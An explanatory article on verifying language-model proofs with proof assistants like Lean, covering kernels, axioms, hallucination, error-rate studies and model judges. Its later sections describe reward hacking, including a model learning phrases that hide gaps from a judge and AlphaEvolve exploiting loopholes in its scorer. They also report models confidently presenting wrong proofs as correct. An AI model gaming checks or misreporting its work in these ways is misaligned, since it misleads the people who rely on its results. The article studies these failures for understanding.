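# Checking language-model mathematics with formal proof systems

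## What does a proof kernel check?

In formal proof checking, a computer program decides whether a mathematical argument follows the rules of a fixed logic. Someone writes the argument in a formal language, much as a programmer writes code, and the program checks it step by step. Such programs are called proof assistants. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* dates the pioneering system, N. G. de Bruijn's Automath, to 1968. Systems in use today include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, and researchers now pair it with language models more often than any other system.

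A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. When someone asks it for a proof, it generates one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The result has the form of a proof, with lemmas and phrases like "it follows that" in the right places. Training can make correct steps much more likely than wrong ones, but the procedure does not check any line against the rules of logic. A reader has to do that afterwards, or a proof assistant can do it if the model writes the proof in the assistant's language.

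### The sum of two even numbers

A number is even if it equals 2k for some natural number k. On paper, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so m + n is the required k. Logicians call such a k a witness.

A formal statement is a theorem in the proof assistant's language, as opposed to English and ordinary notation. Lean's *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official textbook, uses this same example. With the letters changed, the definition and the formal statement look like this:

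```
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b)
```

`Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `∃` means "there exists", and `Prop` marks something that can be true or false. The names `h1` and `h2` stand for the two assumptions. A statement of this kind needs a proof; it is not a calculation that Lean can run until it prints "true". In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) give the example that 3 is odd. The proof consists of the witness 1 and the fact that 3 = 2·1 + 1.

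That proof is an expression in the language, called the proof object (Lean users usually call it a "proof term"). Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense of a kind of value, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof that some k exists with a = 2k is a pair containing a number and a proof that the number satisfies the equation. A proof that one statement implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second. So the proof object for the theorem above is a function that takes two numbers a and b, a pair containing m and a proof that a = 2m, and a pair containing n and a proof that b = 2n. It must return a pair containing some number k and a proof that a + b = 2k.

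Few people write such objects by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that build parts of the object for them. After the statement come the symbols `:= by` and three lines:

```
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines unpack the assumptions and name m, n and the two equations. The third gives m + n as the witness and uses `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, to prove that a + b = 2(m + n). `omega` is a sizeable program with its own search procedure, but a user need not know how it works or whether it has bugs, because the kernel checks the piece of proof object it produces.

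The kernel is the part of Lean that checks whether the finished proof object proves the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide to writing a checker, describes the procedure. The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new and that its statement is well formed, with no unbound variables. It then works out, from the proof object alone, which statement the object proves, and compares that with the statement the author wrote. The two may be written differently, as long as unfolding definitions and computing makes them the same. For instance, 2 + 3 and 5 count as the same because 2 + 3 computes to 5.

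The kernel accepts the pair when the witness is m + n. Substituting m + n for k in "a + b = 2k" gives a + b = 2(m + n), which is exactly what the second half of the pair proves.

Suppose the product mn replaces m + n as the witness. The second half of the pair must then prove a + b = 2mn. `omega` finds no proof of this, and Lean reports an error before anything reaches the kernel. But suppose the author (or a model) bypasses the tactic and pairs mn with the old proof about m + n. The kernel determines that the proof establishes a + b = 2(m + n), which does not match the required a + b = 2mn, so it rejects the object. The theorem covers all a and b, and the kernel treats m and n as unknowns, so it does not accept an equation that holds only for some values. If a = b = 4, then m = n = 2 and both sides equal 8, and someone who tried only that case would think the witness was correct, but for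 a = b = 2 the equation would read 4 = 2.

The rejection applies only to this proof object. The theorem is true, but the kernel does not repair the proof or search for a better witness.

One step of the argument, from 2m + 2n to 2(m + n), uses the distributive law. Lean comes with a proof of this law, called `Nat.mul_add`, and once the kernel has checked that proof, later proofs can cite it by name. A library is a large collection of such definitions and theorems. Mathlib, the community library for Lean, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors when Freer and Subramanian counted them in March 2026. An author can use any of these theorems without understanding its proof, because the kernel checks that the new proof applies the theorem correctly.

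### Gaps and axioms

In Lean, an author can also leave a step unproved on purpose by writing `sorry`. If `sorry` replaces `by omega` in the third line above, Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`, prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`, and continues.

An axiom is a statement that a system accepts without proof. In Lean, it is a constant whose type is the statement, with no proof for the kernel to check. `sorryAx` covers every statement and, according to Lean's manual, "can be used to prove anything". The kernel therefore accepts even the wrong witness mn when it is paired with `sorry`, because the pair has the right type.

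People routinely sketch a long proof by using `sorry` in place of its lemmas' proofs, which they fill in later. A gap is easy to miss when it sits in a lemma far from the theorem that depends on it. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, Lean's usual editor shows a double check mark next to a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof is incomplete somewhere.

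Users can also declare their own axioms. Suppose one declares that 2m + 2n = 2mn for all m and n. The kernel then accepts mn as the witness that 2m + 2n is even, with no gap in the proof and no warning. It also accepts a proof of 4 = 2, by setting m = n = 1, and any statement can be derived from that false equation. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual gives a shorter example, which assumes a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 in one line. Lean can only print a new axiom's name, so the reader has to judge whether it is consistent with the others.

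For ordinary mathematics the list should contain at most three names, all of them standard:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. One can construct the integers this way, for example, from pairs of natural numbers in which (5, 3) and (4, 2) stand for the same difference.
- `Classical.choice` yields an element of any nonempty type without specifying which, so that a proof can show that something exists and give no witness.

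If `Lean.trustCompiler` appears among a proof's axioms, the proof relies on the output of Lean's compiler, which has far more code than the kernel.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from its axioms. It is complete if it accepts every correct proof; a search method is complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. A checker with only one of these properties can be useless, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

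A kernel needs soundness and can do without completeness, because the two kinds of error differ so much in cost. If the kernel turns away a correct proof, perhaps because a computation inside it exhausts the memory, the author breaks the step into smaller ones and tries again. A single false theorem in the library is another matter. Later authors cite theorems without rereading their proofs, and one contradiction is enough to prove anything. (A kernel that turned away most correct proofs would be a nuisance, of course, so in practice its developers want it to accept as many as it safely can.)

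Soundness is relative to the axioms. The kernel is working correctly when it accepts 4 = 2 from the false axiom above, because 4 = 2 follows from that axiom. The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the author had mistyped the definition of "even", the kernel would have checked a proof about some other property. The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives 17 + 18 = 35 as an example of a theorem that Lean will certify and that interests nobody.

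### Large programs search and small ones check

The division of labour between `omega` and the kernel works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain that provability is undecidable, but whether a given object is a proof of a given statement is decidable. No program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A program could list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each in turn, and it would eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, it would run for ever, and an observer can't tell while it runs whether it will ever find one. A checker only has to go through one finite object.

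The gap between finding a proof and checking it is just as wide for statements that do have proofs. If a proof takes twenty steps and ten moves are possible at each, there are 10^20 sequences to search but only twenty steps to check. Checking can still be slow when a proof includes a long calculation. The proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, rests on 633 configurations and millions of cases. But checking requires no new ideas. In the example, someone had to think of m + n, and after that they only had to multiply out.

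Two software designs use this asymmetry. The first goes back to Robin Milner, whose Stanford LCF of 1972 stored every proof in full. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with this system. Stored proofs used up the memory, since the machine could address little more than one megabyte and dozens of researchers shared it, and users could not easily add their own proof commands. To save memory, Milner designed the successor, Edinburgh LCF, to keep theorems but discard the steps that proved them.

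Once the steps are discarded, something else must prevent a program from declaring a theorem without proving it. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type, a kind of value that only a short list of operations can produce. The ready-made values are the axioms, the operations are the rules of inference, and the type checker of ML, the programming language Milner designed for the purpose, blocks every other way of producing a theorem. Users could then program whatever tactics they liked, because a tactic can return a theorem only by calling the rules, however it searches. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes a 1979 preface in which the system's developers promised that "all values of type thm must be theorems". A tactic that tried the witness mn would find no sequence of rules that ends in a + b = 2mn for all even a and b, so it would return no theorem.

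The second design keeps the proof object. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain that a proof may take up several megabytes, but the program that verifies it is small enough for a logician to inspect. Anyone who distrusts that program can check the proof with another one.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that the two designs, which people often conflate, are alternatives with different drawbacks. An LCF system saves memory but issues no certificate that an outsider could check, so the outsider has to trust its one kernel. A system with proof objects can provide the certificate but needs more storage. Isabelle follows the LCF design, while Rocq and Lean keep proof objects. Under either design, a language model is untrusted, as tactics are. Freer and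 Subramanian remark that it can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, since confidence in the result comes from the kernel.

Lean's kernels are much smaller than Mathlib, which has more than a million lines by Lean's own account. The same lecture notes put Lean's reference kernel, written in C++, at about 8,000 lines of code. In March 2026, de Moura put nanoda, a complete checker written in Rust that shares no code with the reference kernel, at under 5,000. A kernel is still not a trivial program. It has to compute with definitions, and usually with large numbers as well, and ammkrn warns that writing one "is not an afternoon project", though a determined amateur can do it.

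*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes another checker, written in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the reference kernel and can check all of Mathlib. Because Lean is also a language for writing proofs, Carneiro could begin to prove theorems about the checker, and reports a proof that parts of it are correct.

Independent checkers matter because kernels are software, and developers have found faults in them. Someone who relies on one checker trusts Lean's logic, the checker's programmers, the compiler they used and the hardware it runs on. ammkrn suggests picturing what each checker depends on as a circle that overlaps the others, so that a false theorem passes every checker only if the fault lies where all the circles overlap. Paulson is less impressed by this than most, since to a sceptical mathematician a second checker is "still a great heap of computer code". He would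 like proof scripts to be readable, with their intermediate claims written out, so that people can follow the argument without trusting any program. Readable steps can also help people notice a wrong definition, which a kernel can't do, because the proof then tends to take a turn that a reader did not expect.

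## Why can a language model's unchecked proof not be relied on?

A language model hallucinates when it fluently presents something false as true, such as a lemma that does not exist or a step that does not follow. In a mathematical argument, the error may be confined to a single line, with no sign of it in the surrounding text. The way developers train models largely explains why this happens.

### How training leads to false steps

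A language model is first trained on a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead to errors even if every document were correct.

Their argument links writing statements to judging them. Take all plausible-looking statements and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A language model gives each statement a probability, so one can turn it into a judge: if the probability is above a certain threshold, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The paper proves that

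error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets and δ measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. There are usually many more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small too. It follows that a model whose probabilities do not separate valid statements from errors will also write errors.

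Birthdays are the clearest case because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

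The number a lemma has in someone else's article is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, so nobody can work it out from the lemma's content. Whether a proof step is valid does follow a pattern, set by logic, but that pattern can be hard to learn from text. For example, "Since n divides ab, n divides a or n divides b" is correct when n is prime but wrong when n = 6, a = 4 and b = 3, even though the wording is the same.

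The paper points out that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Developers could use the second stage, post-training, to make models admit uncertainty more often, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.

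Scoring only the final answer also leaves the steps unchecked. Developers like to train models on problems with known answers, because a program can compare the model's answer with the key. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, so training rewards the whole solution, including a rule that would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. Developers can reward complete proofs instead, but then they need a grader that can recognise wrong proofs.

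### Common faults

The faults in model-written proofs tend to be of a few kinds:

- The proof cites something that does not exist or that says something else. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a plausible title and none gave the right one. An invented lemma works in the same way, with a name and a statement that sound familiar.
- The proof skips the step that matters. "The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink to zero, so the sum is finite" has the form of a deduction, but the sum grows beyond every bound.
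- The proof answers a different question. Asked to show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, a model might show that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246, which is a known theorem, and announce that it has solved the original problem.
- The proof covers a special case and claims the general one. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, it writes both numbers as 2m and obtains 4m. The conclusion is true, but the argument only covers a number added to itself.

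The first two faults appeared in June 2026, when First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested four systems on ten unpublished problems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that the systems still hallucinated when told to double-check their references. Spider's Web's Polish-language article *Algorytmy wyłożyły się na zadaniach od matematyków. Nasz mózg wciąż wygrywa* (2026) reports that some answers looked very professional at first sight but avoided exactly the step the proof depended on.

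A model's tone does not show whether its proof is correct. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of several models searching for proofs together, reproduces an attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro that presented a problem as resolved with the value 3/5. This contradicted a known impossibility result, a bound of 2/3, which the attempt described as loose. Both the claimed resolution and the description of the bound were wrong.

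### How errors add up over a long proof

A proof with one wrong step does not establish its theorem until someone repairs the step, and sometimes nobody can. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, three of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 were withdrawn within days because of a sign error.

Suppose each step of a proof is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. A 20-step proof then has an 82 per cent chance of being free of errors, but a 200-step proof has a chance of only 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. To raise that to even 90 per cent, the model would have to make no more than about one error in 1,900 steps.

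This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally reliable. In practice neither assumption holds, and the two failures change the result in opposite directions. At an average error rate of 1 per cent, a proof of 200 steps contains two wrong steps on average. Errors may come in batches, because a false lemma near the beginning invalidates every step that uses it. If they always come in batches of twenty, only about one proof in ten contains a batch, and about 90 per cent of proofs are free of error.

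Suppose instead that 196 of the steps are routine and never fail, while the other four need an idea and each succeed half the time. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the proof is correct only if all four difficult steps succeed, which happens one time in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Research proofs are probably closer to this case, given the reports of answers that fail at the deciding step. The calculation also ignores that models can reread a draft and correct it. The figure of 13 per cent therefore doesn't predict how often any actual system succeeds, which has to be measured. It does show that a per-step reliability that sounds excellent can be far too low for a long proof.

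### Measured error rates

*Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, is the best-known early measurement. In March 2025 it reported that human experts had graded models' full proofs of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and that nearly every model had earned less than 5 per cent of the marks. Only four months later, as Liu recounts, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists, rather than the Olympiad itself, graded that attempt, but Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same score with official certification.

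Research problems are a harder test, and the most informative study of them concerns the conjectures of Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects in a public database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia includes a checker of its own, which reviews proofs in ordinary language, and 212 answers came through it as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these answers. They marked 12 as ambiguous and reached a definite verdict on the other 200:

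| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only on a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as meant | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that Aletheia's own checker accepted were wrong. The share was presumably higher among everything Aletheia wrote. These figures are approximate because most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant area and worked quickly, which may have made their grading less accurate.

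The 50 answers in the middle row contain no false step. Most arose because nobody had told Aletheia the database's conventions, so it interpreted a technical term in a different but legitimate sense. "Convolution", for example, names more than one operation in number theory. In other cases the website had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős himself had stated it badly. Many of the problems that resulted were trivial. Checking the steps more carefully would not have exposed any of these answers, and Feng and colleagues write that establishing what a problem meant and whether someone had already solved it took longer than any other part of the work. Eight of the 13 answers in the last row matched solutions already in the literature. The other five seemed new, but the team's experts thought that none would make a research paper by itself.

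Aletheia dates from late 2025, and an open problem may be too hard for anyone to solve. First Proof is a fairer test because its contributors supply statements they have proved in their own research but not published, so a proof exists but is not available to any model. In the first batch, in February 2026, publicly available models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, of which two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

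First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a test of ten new problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. Systems had one attempt per problem, without human help, and about thirty referees judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that combines several commercial models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Both results were two problems better than in June. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

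The organisers had also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs, so that a system would score better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. This is close to the reform that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It does not seem to have stopped Astra from submitting wrong proofs. The referees assessed the citations in ten Astra solutions, so Astra apparently submitted the three that did not count as correct along with the rest. The citations were adequate in only four of the ten. Ten problems are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A score of seven out of ten is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent.

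*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 25 November 2026) covers more proofs, with less control over how people produced them. It reports on a public contest with eight problems whose solutions were unpublished and two open conjectures, all about formulas for constants such as π. Most entrants named the AI models they had used, and the organisers believe that the others used AI too. Mathematicians graded 137 proofs for the eight solved problems as Correct, Partial or Major Issues. Each verdict covered at most 39.4 per cent of the proofs, so at least six in ten were not graded Correct. Yet every formula was true, and anyone could have confirmed it numerically to many digits. Such a test supports the formula but doesn't show whether the proof is correct.

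Some amateurs in the same contest did produce complete proofs, and one entrant with no higher education in mathematics found a solution simpler than the organisers' own. When the organisers posted the problems, the models then in common use could not solve any of them from a single prompt.

### Finding the wrong proofs by reading

The best systems of late 2026 are right more often than not on research problems with short proofs, and one was right nine times out of ten. A reader given ten proofs from that system still has to find out which one is wrong. The problem grows when results build on each other. If a theorem depends on ten earlier results, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35 per cent.

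Readers could once use the quality of the writing as a quick first check on a proof. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao recalls that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, who emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. A model imitates the style of good papers whether or not its argument is correct. Poor writing can also make a correct proof look wrong. First Proof's referees gave negative marks for exposition to a third of the responses from ProofCouncil, the system with the most correct proofs.

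Close reading of a proof is slow and fallible, even for experts. OpenAI entered an unreleased model in First Proof's first batch. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the company at first believed the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) report that copies of GPT-5, some writing proofs and others criticising them, solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems and nearly a third of 66 published conjectures. But they warn above the abstract that "none of the 'proofs' mentioned herein should be taken as correct", because checking was taking much longer than they had expected.

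Mathematicians make mistakes too. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. But a human author who publishes a proof is responsible for it, and Feng and colleagues think this is a reason for people to write the papers even when a model found the mathematics. A model can also produce proofs much faster than referees can read them.

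Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who is working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, describes how an error got past him in Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, which are objects in algebraic geometry, so he gave some classic papers to two models, Fable and ChatGPT, and had them write an exposition together. He read it, noticed nothing wrong, and passed it to a group called Logos, which was about to try out its AI tool for developing mathematics in Lean. The next day Logos told him that one of the claims was false and showed him an explicit counterexample. The models had misdescribed a standard construction. Buzzard was impressed that the reply was a counterexample, which settles the matter, because human referees often write that an argument is hard to follow, and the author can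 answer that with more explanation.

That same week, a correspondent sent him a 12-page document with a claimed counterexample, by OpenAI's model Sol, to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, also about group schemes. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Fable. He confirmed in less than five minutes that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it matched the claim in the document, and that Lean accepted the proof.

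## Why is a second model not enough to check the first?

Buzzard asked for Lean because he did not want to read informal proofs written by AI. An easier way to avoid reading them is to ask another language model whether they are correct. Such a model judge reads ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody has to translate the proof into a formal language. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so a model might be able to grade proofs it could not have written.

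A second model that checks proofs rejects some correct ones and accepts some wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Even when this rate is low, most of the proofs it accepts may be wrong if the first model rarely produces a correct one.

### How likely is an accepted proof to be right?

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, s the chance that the judge accepts a right proof, and e the false acceptance rate. The judge can accept an attempt in two ways. Either the attempt is right and the judge accepts it, which has probability ps, or the attempt is wrong and the judge accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)e. The share of accepted proofs that are right is therefore

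P(right given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

Suppose the problem is hard, so that only 1 per cent of attempts are right (p = 0.01), and the judge seems good, accepting 90 per cent of right proofs (s = 0.9) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (e = 0.05). Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and the judge accepts 90 of them. The other 9,900 are wrong and the judge accepts 495 of those. The judge gives the correct verdict on about 95 per cent of all attempts, but only 90 of the 585 proofs it accepts, or about 15 per cent, are right.

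If e = 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the judge accepts 90 proofs and all of them are right, so the probability is 100 per cent. It would still be 100 per cent if s were only 0.1, but the user would need about 1,000 attempts for each accepted proof instead of about 111. This is why a proof kernel needs soundness much more than completeness.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies a proof's odds of being right by s/e. In the example, s/e is 18, so the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. For an accepted proof to be right 90 per cent of the time, s/e would have to be 891, so the judge could accept only about one in every thousand wrong proofs.

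Fewer than a third of the answers that Aletheia's checker accepted on the Erdős problems were free of false steps. The formula gives about that share if, for example, 5 per cent of the attempts were right and the checker was about nine times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

### Repeated attempts

If the claim is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is wrong. Suppose a model tries to prove such a claim 500 times, and the judge accepts a wrong proof 1 per cent of the time (e = 0.01). If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the judge rejects all 500 attempts is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. The user therefore has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted proof of a false claim. Someone who does not know about the other attempts may mistake the judge's approval for strong evidence.

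Repetition causes trouble with true claims too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that write short computer programs and try again until one passes a set of tests, which serves as the judge. They then ran much more thorough tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' programs passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones more often than stronger models' programs did. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

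They also give a simple mathematical model of why later attempts are less trustworthy, using figures measured for one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87 per cent of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13 per cent of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 84 per cent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right. If the tests reject the first program, the task is probably a hard one, so the share falls to 58 per cent on the second attempt and 42 per cent on the third.

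It can therefore be best to stop early even if computing costs nothing. In one experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, where a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. These were coding tasks and the models are old, but the ceiling does not depend on either, since asking again does not lower e. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the exception. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can only help.

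### Training against a fallible checker

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the proofs. The model writes many attempts, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of text more likely. This is more dangerous than repeated sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The rate e is an average over the wrong proofs that a particular model writes, so training can change e by changing which wrong proofs the model writes.

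Suppose a judge tends to overlook a missing step when a proof says "a standard argument shows". The model uses the phrase only occasionally at first, but each time the judge misses a gap because of it, training makes the model more likely to use it again. The trick can spread faster than mathematical skill because it works on almost any problem, while the idea behind a correct proof may only help with a few similar ones. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

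Take the earlier example again, with p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and e = 0.05. Suppose training doubles p to 0.02 but raises e to 0.5. The judge used to accept about 6 per cent of attempts and now accepts 51 per cent, which looks like great progress. But the share of accepted proofs that are right has dropped from 15 per cent to less than 4 per cent. (If the kernel's verdict is the reward, a wrong proof earns nothing, apart from the rare case of a fault in the kernel.)

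The same problem arose without any training in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs that search for mathematical objects. A language model alters the better programs, and a user-written scorer rates what each new program finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. But the team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scorer instead of solutions.

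One loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer tested it only at certain points. For instance, a function may have to be at least zero on the interval from 0 to 1. If the scorer checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, even though it is negative everywhere else in the interval. Another loophole involved unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

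Tao, who took part in the project, describes another case in a blog post reproduced as *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices equally distant from it, but their first scorer accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Such a scorer also accepts a polygon whose vertices nearly coincide, because all the distances are then close to zero and so nearly equal. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, likewise warns that a perfect score can result from weak tests or a defect in the scoring.

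Mathematicians can often correct a numerical scorer's errors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a separate check after the search. The check rounds the solution to fractions, replaces each logarithm with a fraction that errs on the safe side, and recomputes everything exactly, so that rounding errors cannot produce a false bound. This works because a program can evaluate an inequality between fractions exactly, but it cannot check a proof written in prose the same way until someone has written the proof in a formal language.

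### How well do models judge?

An early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that the models it tested became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers and tried again. On a sample of 200 school-level word problems, GPT-4 got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after one review and 89.0 per cent after two. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

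Having several copies of a model criticise each other did not add much. In the same study, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and got 83.0 per cent right. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2 per cent.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of judging error. They used tasks for which an ordinary program can check any answer:

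- In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type. It either answered once, revised its answer for up to 15 rounds while acting as its own judge, or answered the same question up to 25 times until a sound checker accepted an answer. Separate tests measured s and e for GPT-4 as a judge.

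| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as judge | Sound checker | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 42% | 79% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 44% | 4% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 72% | 85% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 14% | 3% | 0.5% |

Judging its own work made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, while the sound checker helped on all of them. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4 per cent of right colourings and 6.5 per cent of wrong ones, so its approval made a colouring slightly less likely to be right. In Mystery Blocksworld, its false acceptance rate, e, was very low, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A low e alone therefore doesn't show that a checker is good, and anyone who reports e should report s as well.

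Newer models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4, but they still make this kind of mistake. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often call wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious. They describe the false acceptance rates as high but give no figure. They also found that when their own model wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even though a separately trained judge easily found the faults.

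The Aletheia results come from a stronger system on harder problems, but they do not give e. Calculating e also requires the number of wrong answers the checker rejected. If Aletheia produced a great many wrong answers, its checker may have had quite a low e and still accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

### Training a better judge

The best argument for model judges is that recent systems have done so well without a proof assistant. The OpenAI model and Gemini Deep Think both reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues regard Deep Think's result as evidence that a language model can verify complex proofs, but human graders awarded the marks. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, contrasts these two systems with Seed-Prover, which proved five of the six problems in Lean, and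 points out that only Seed-Prover's proofs can be checked by machine.

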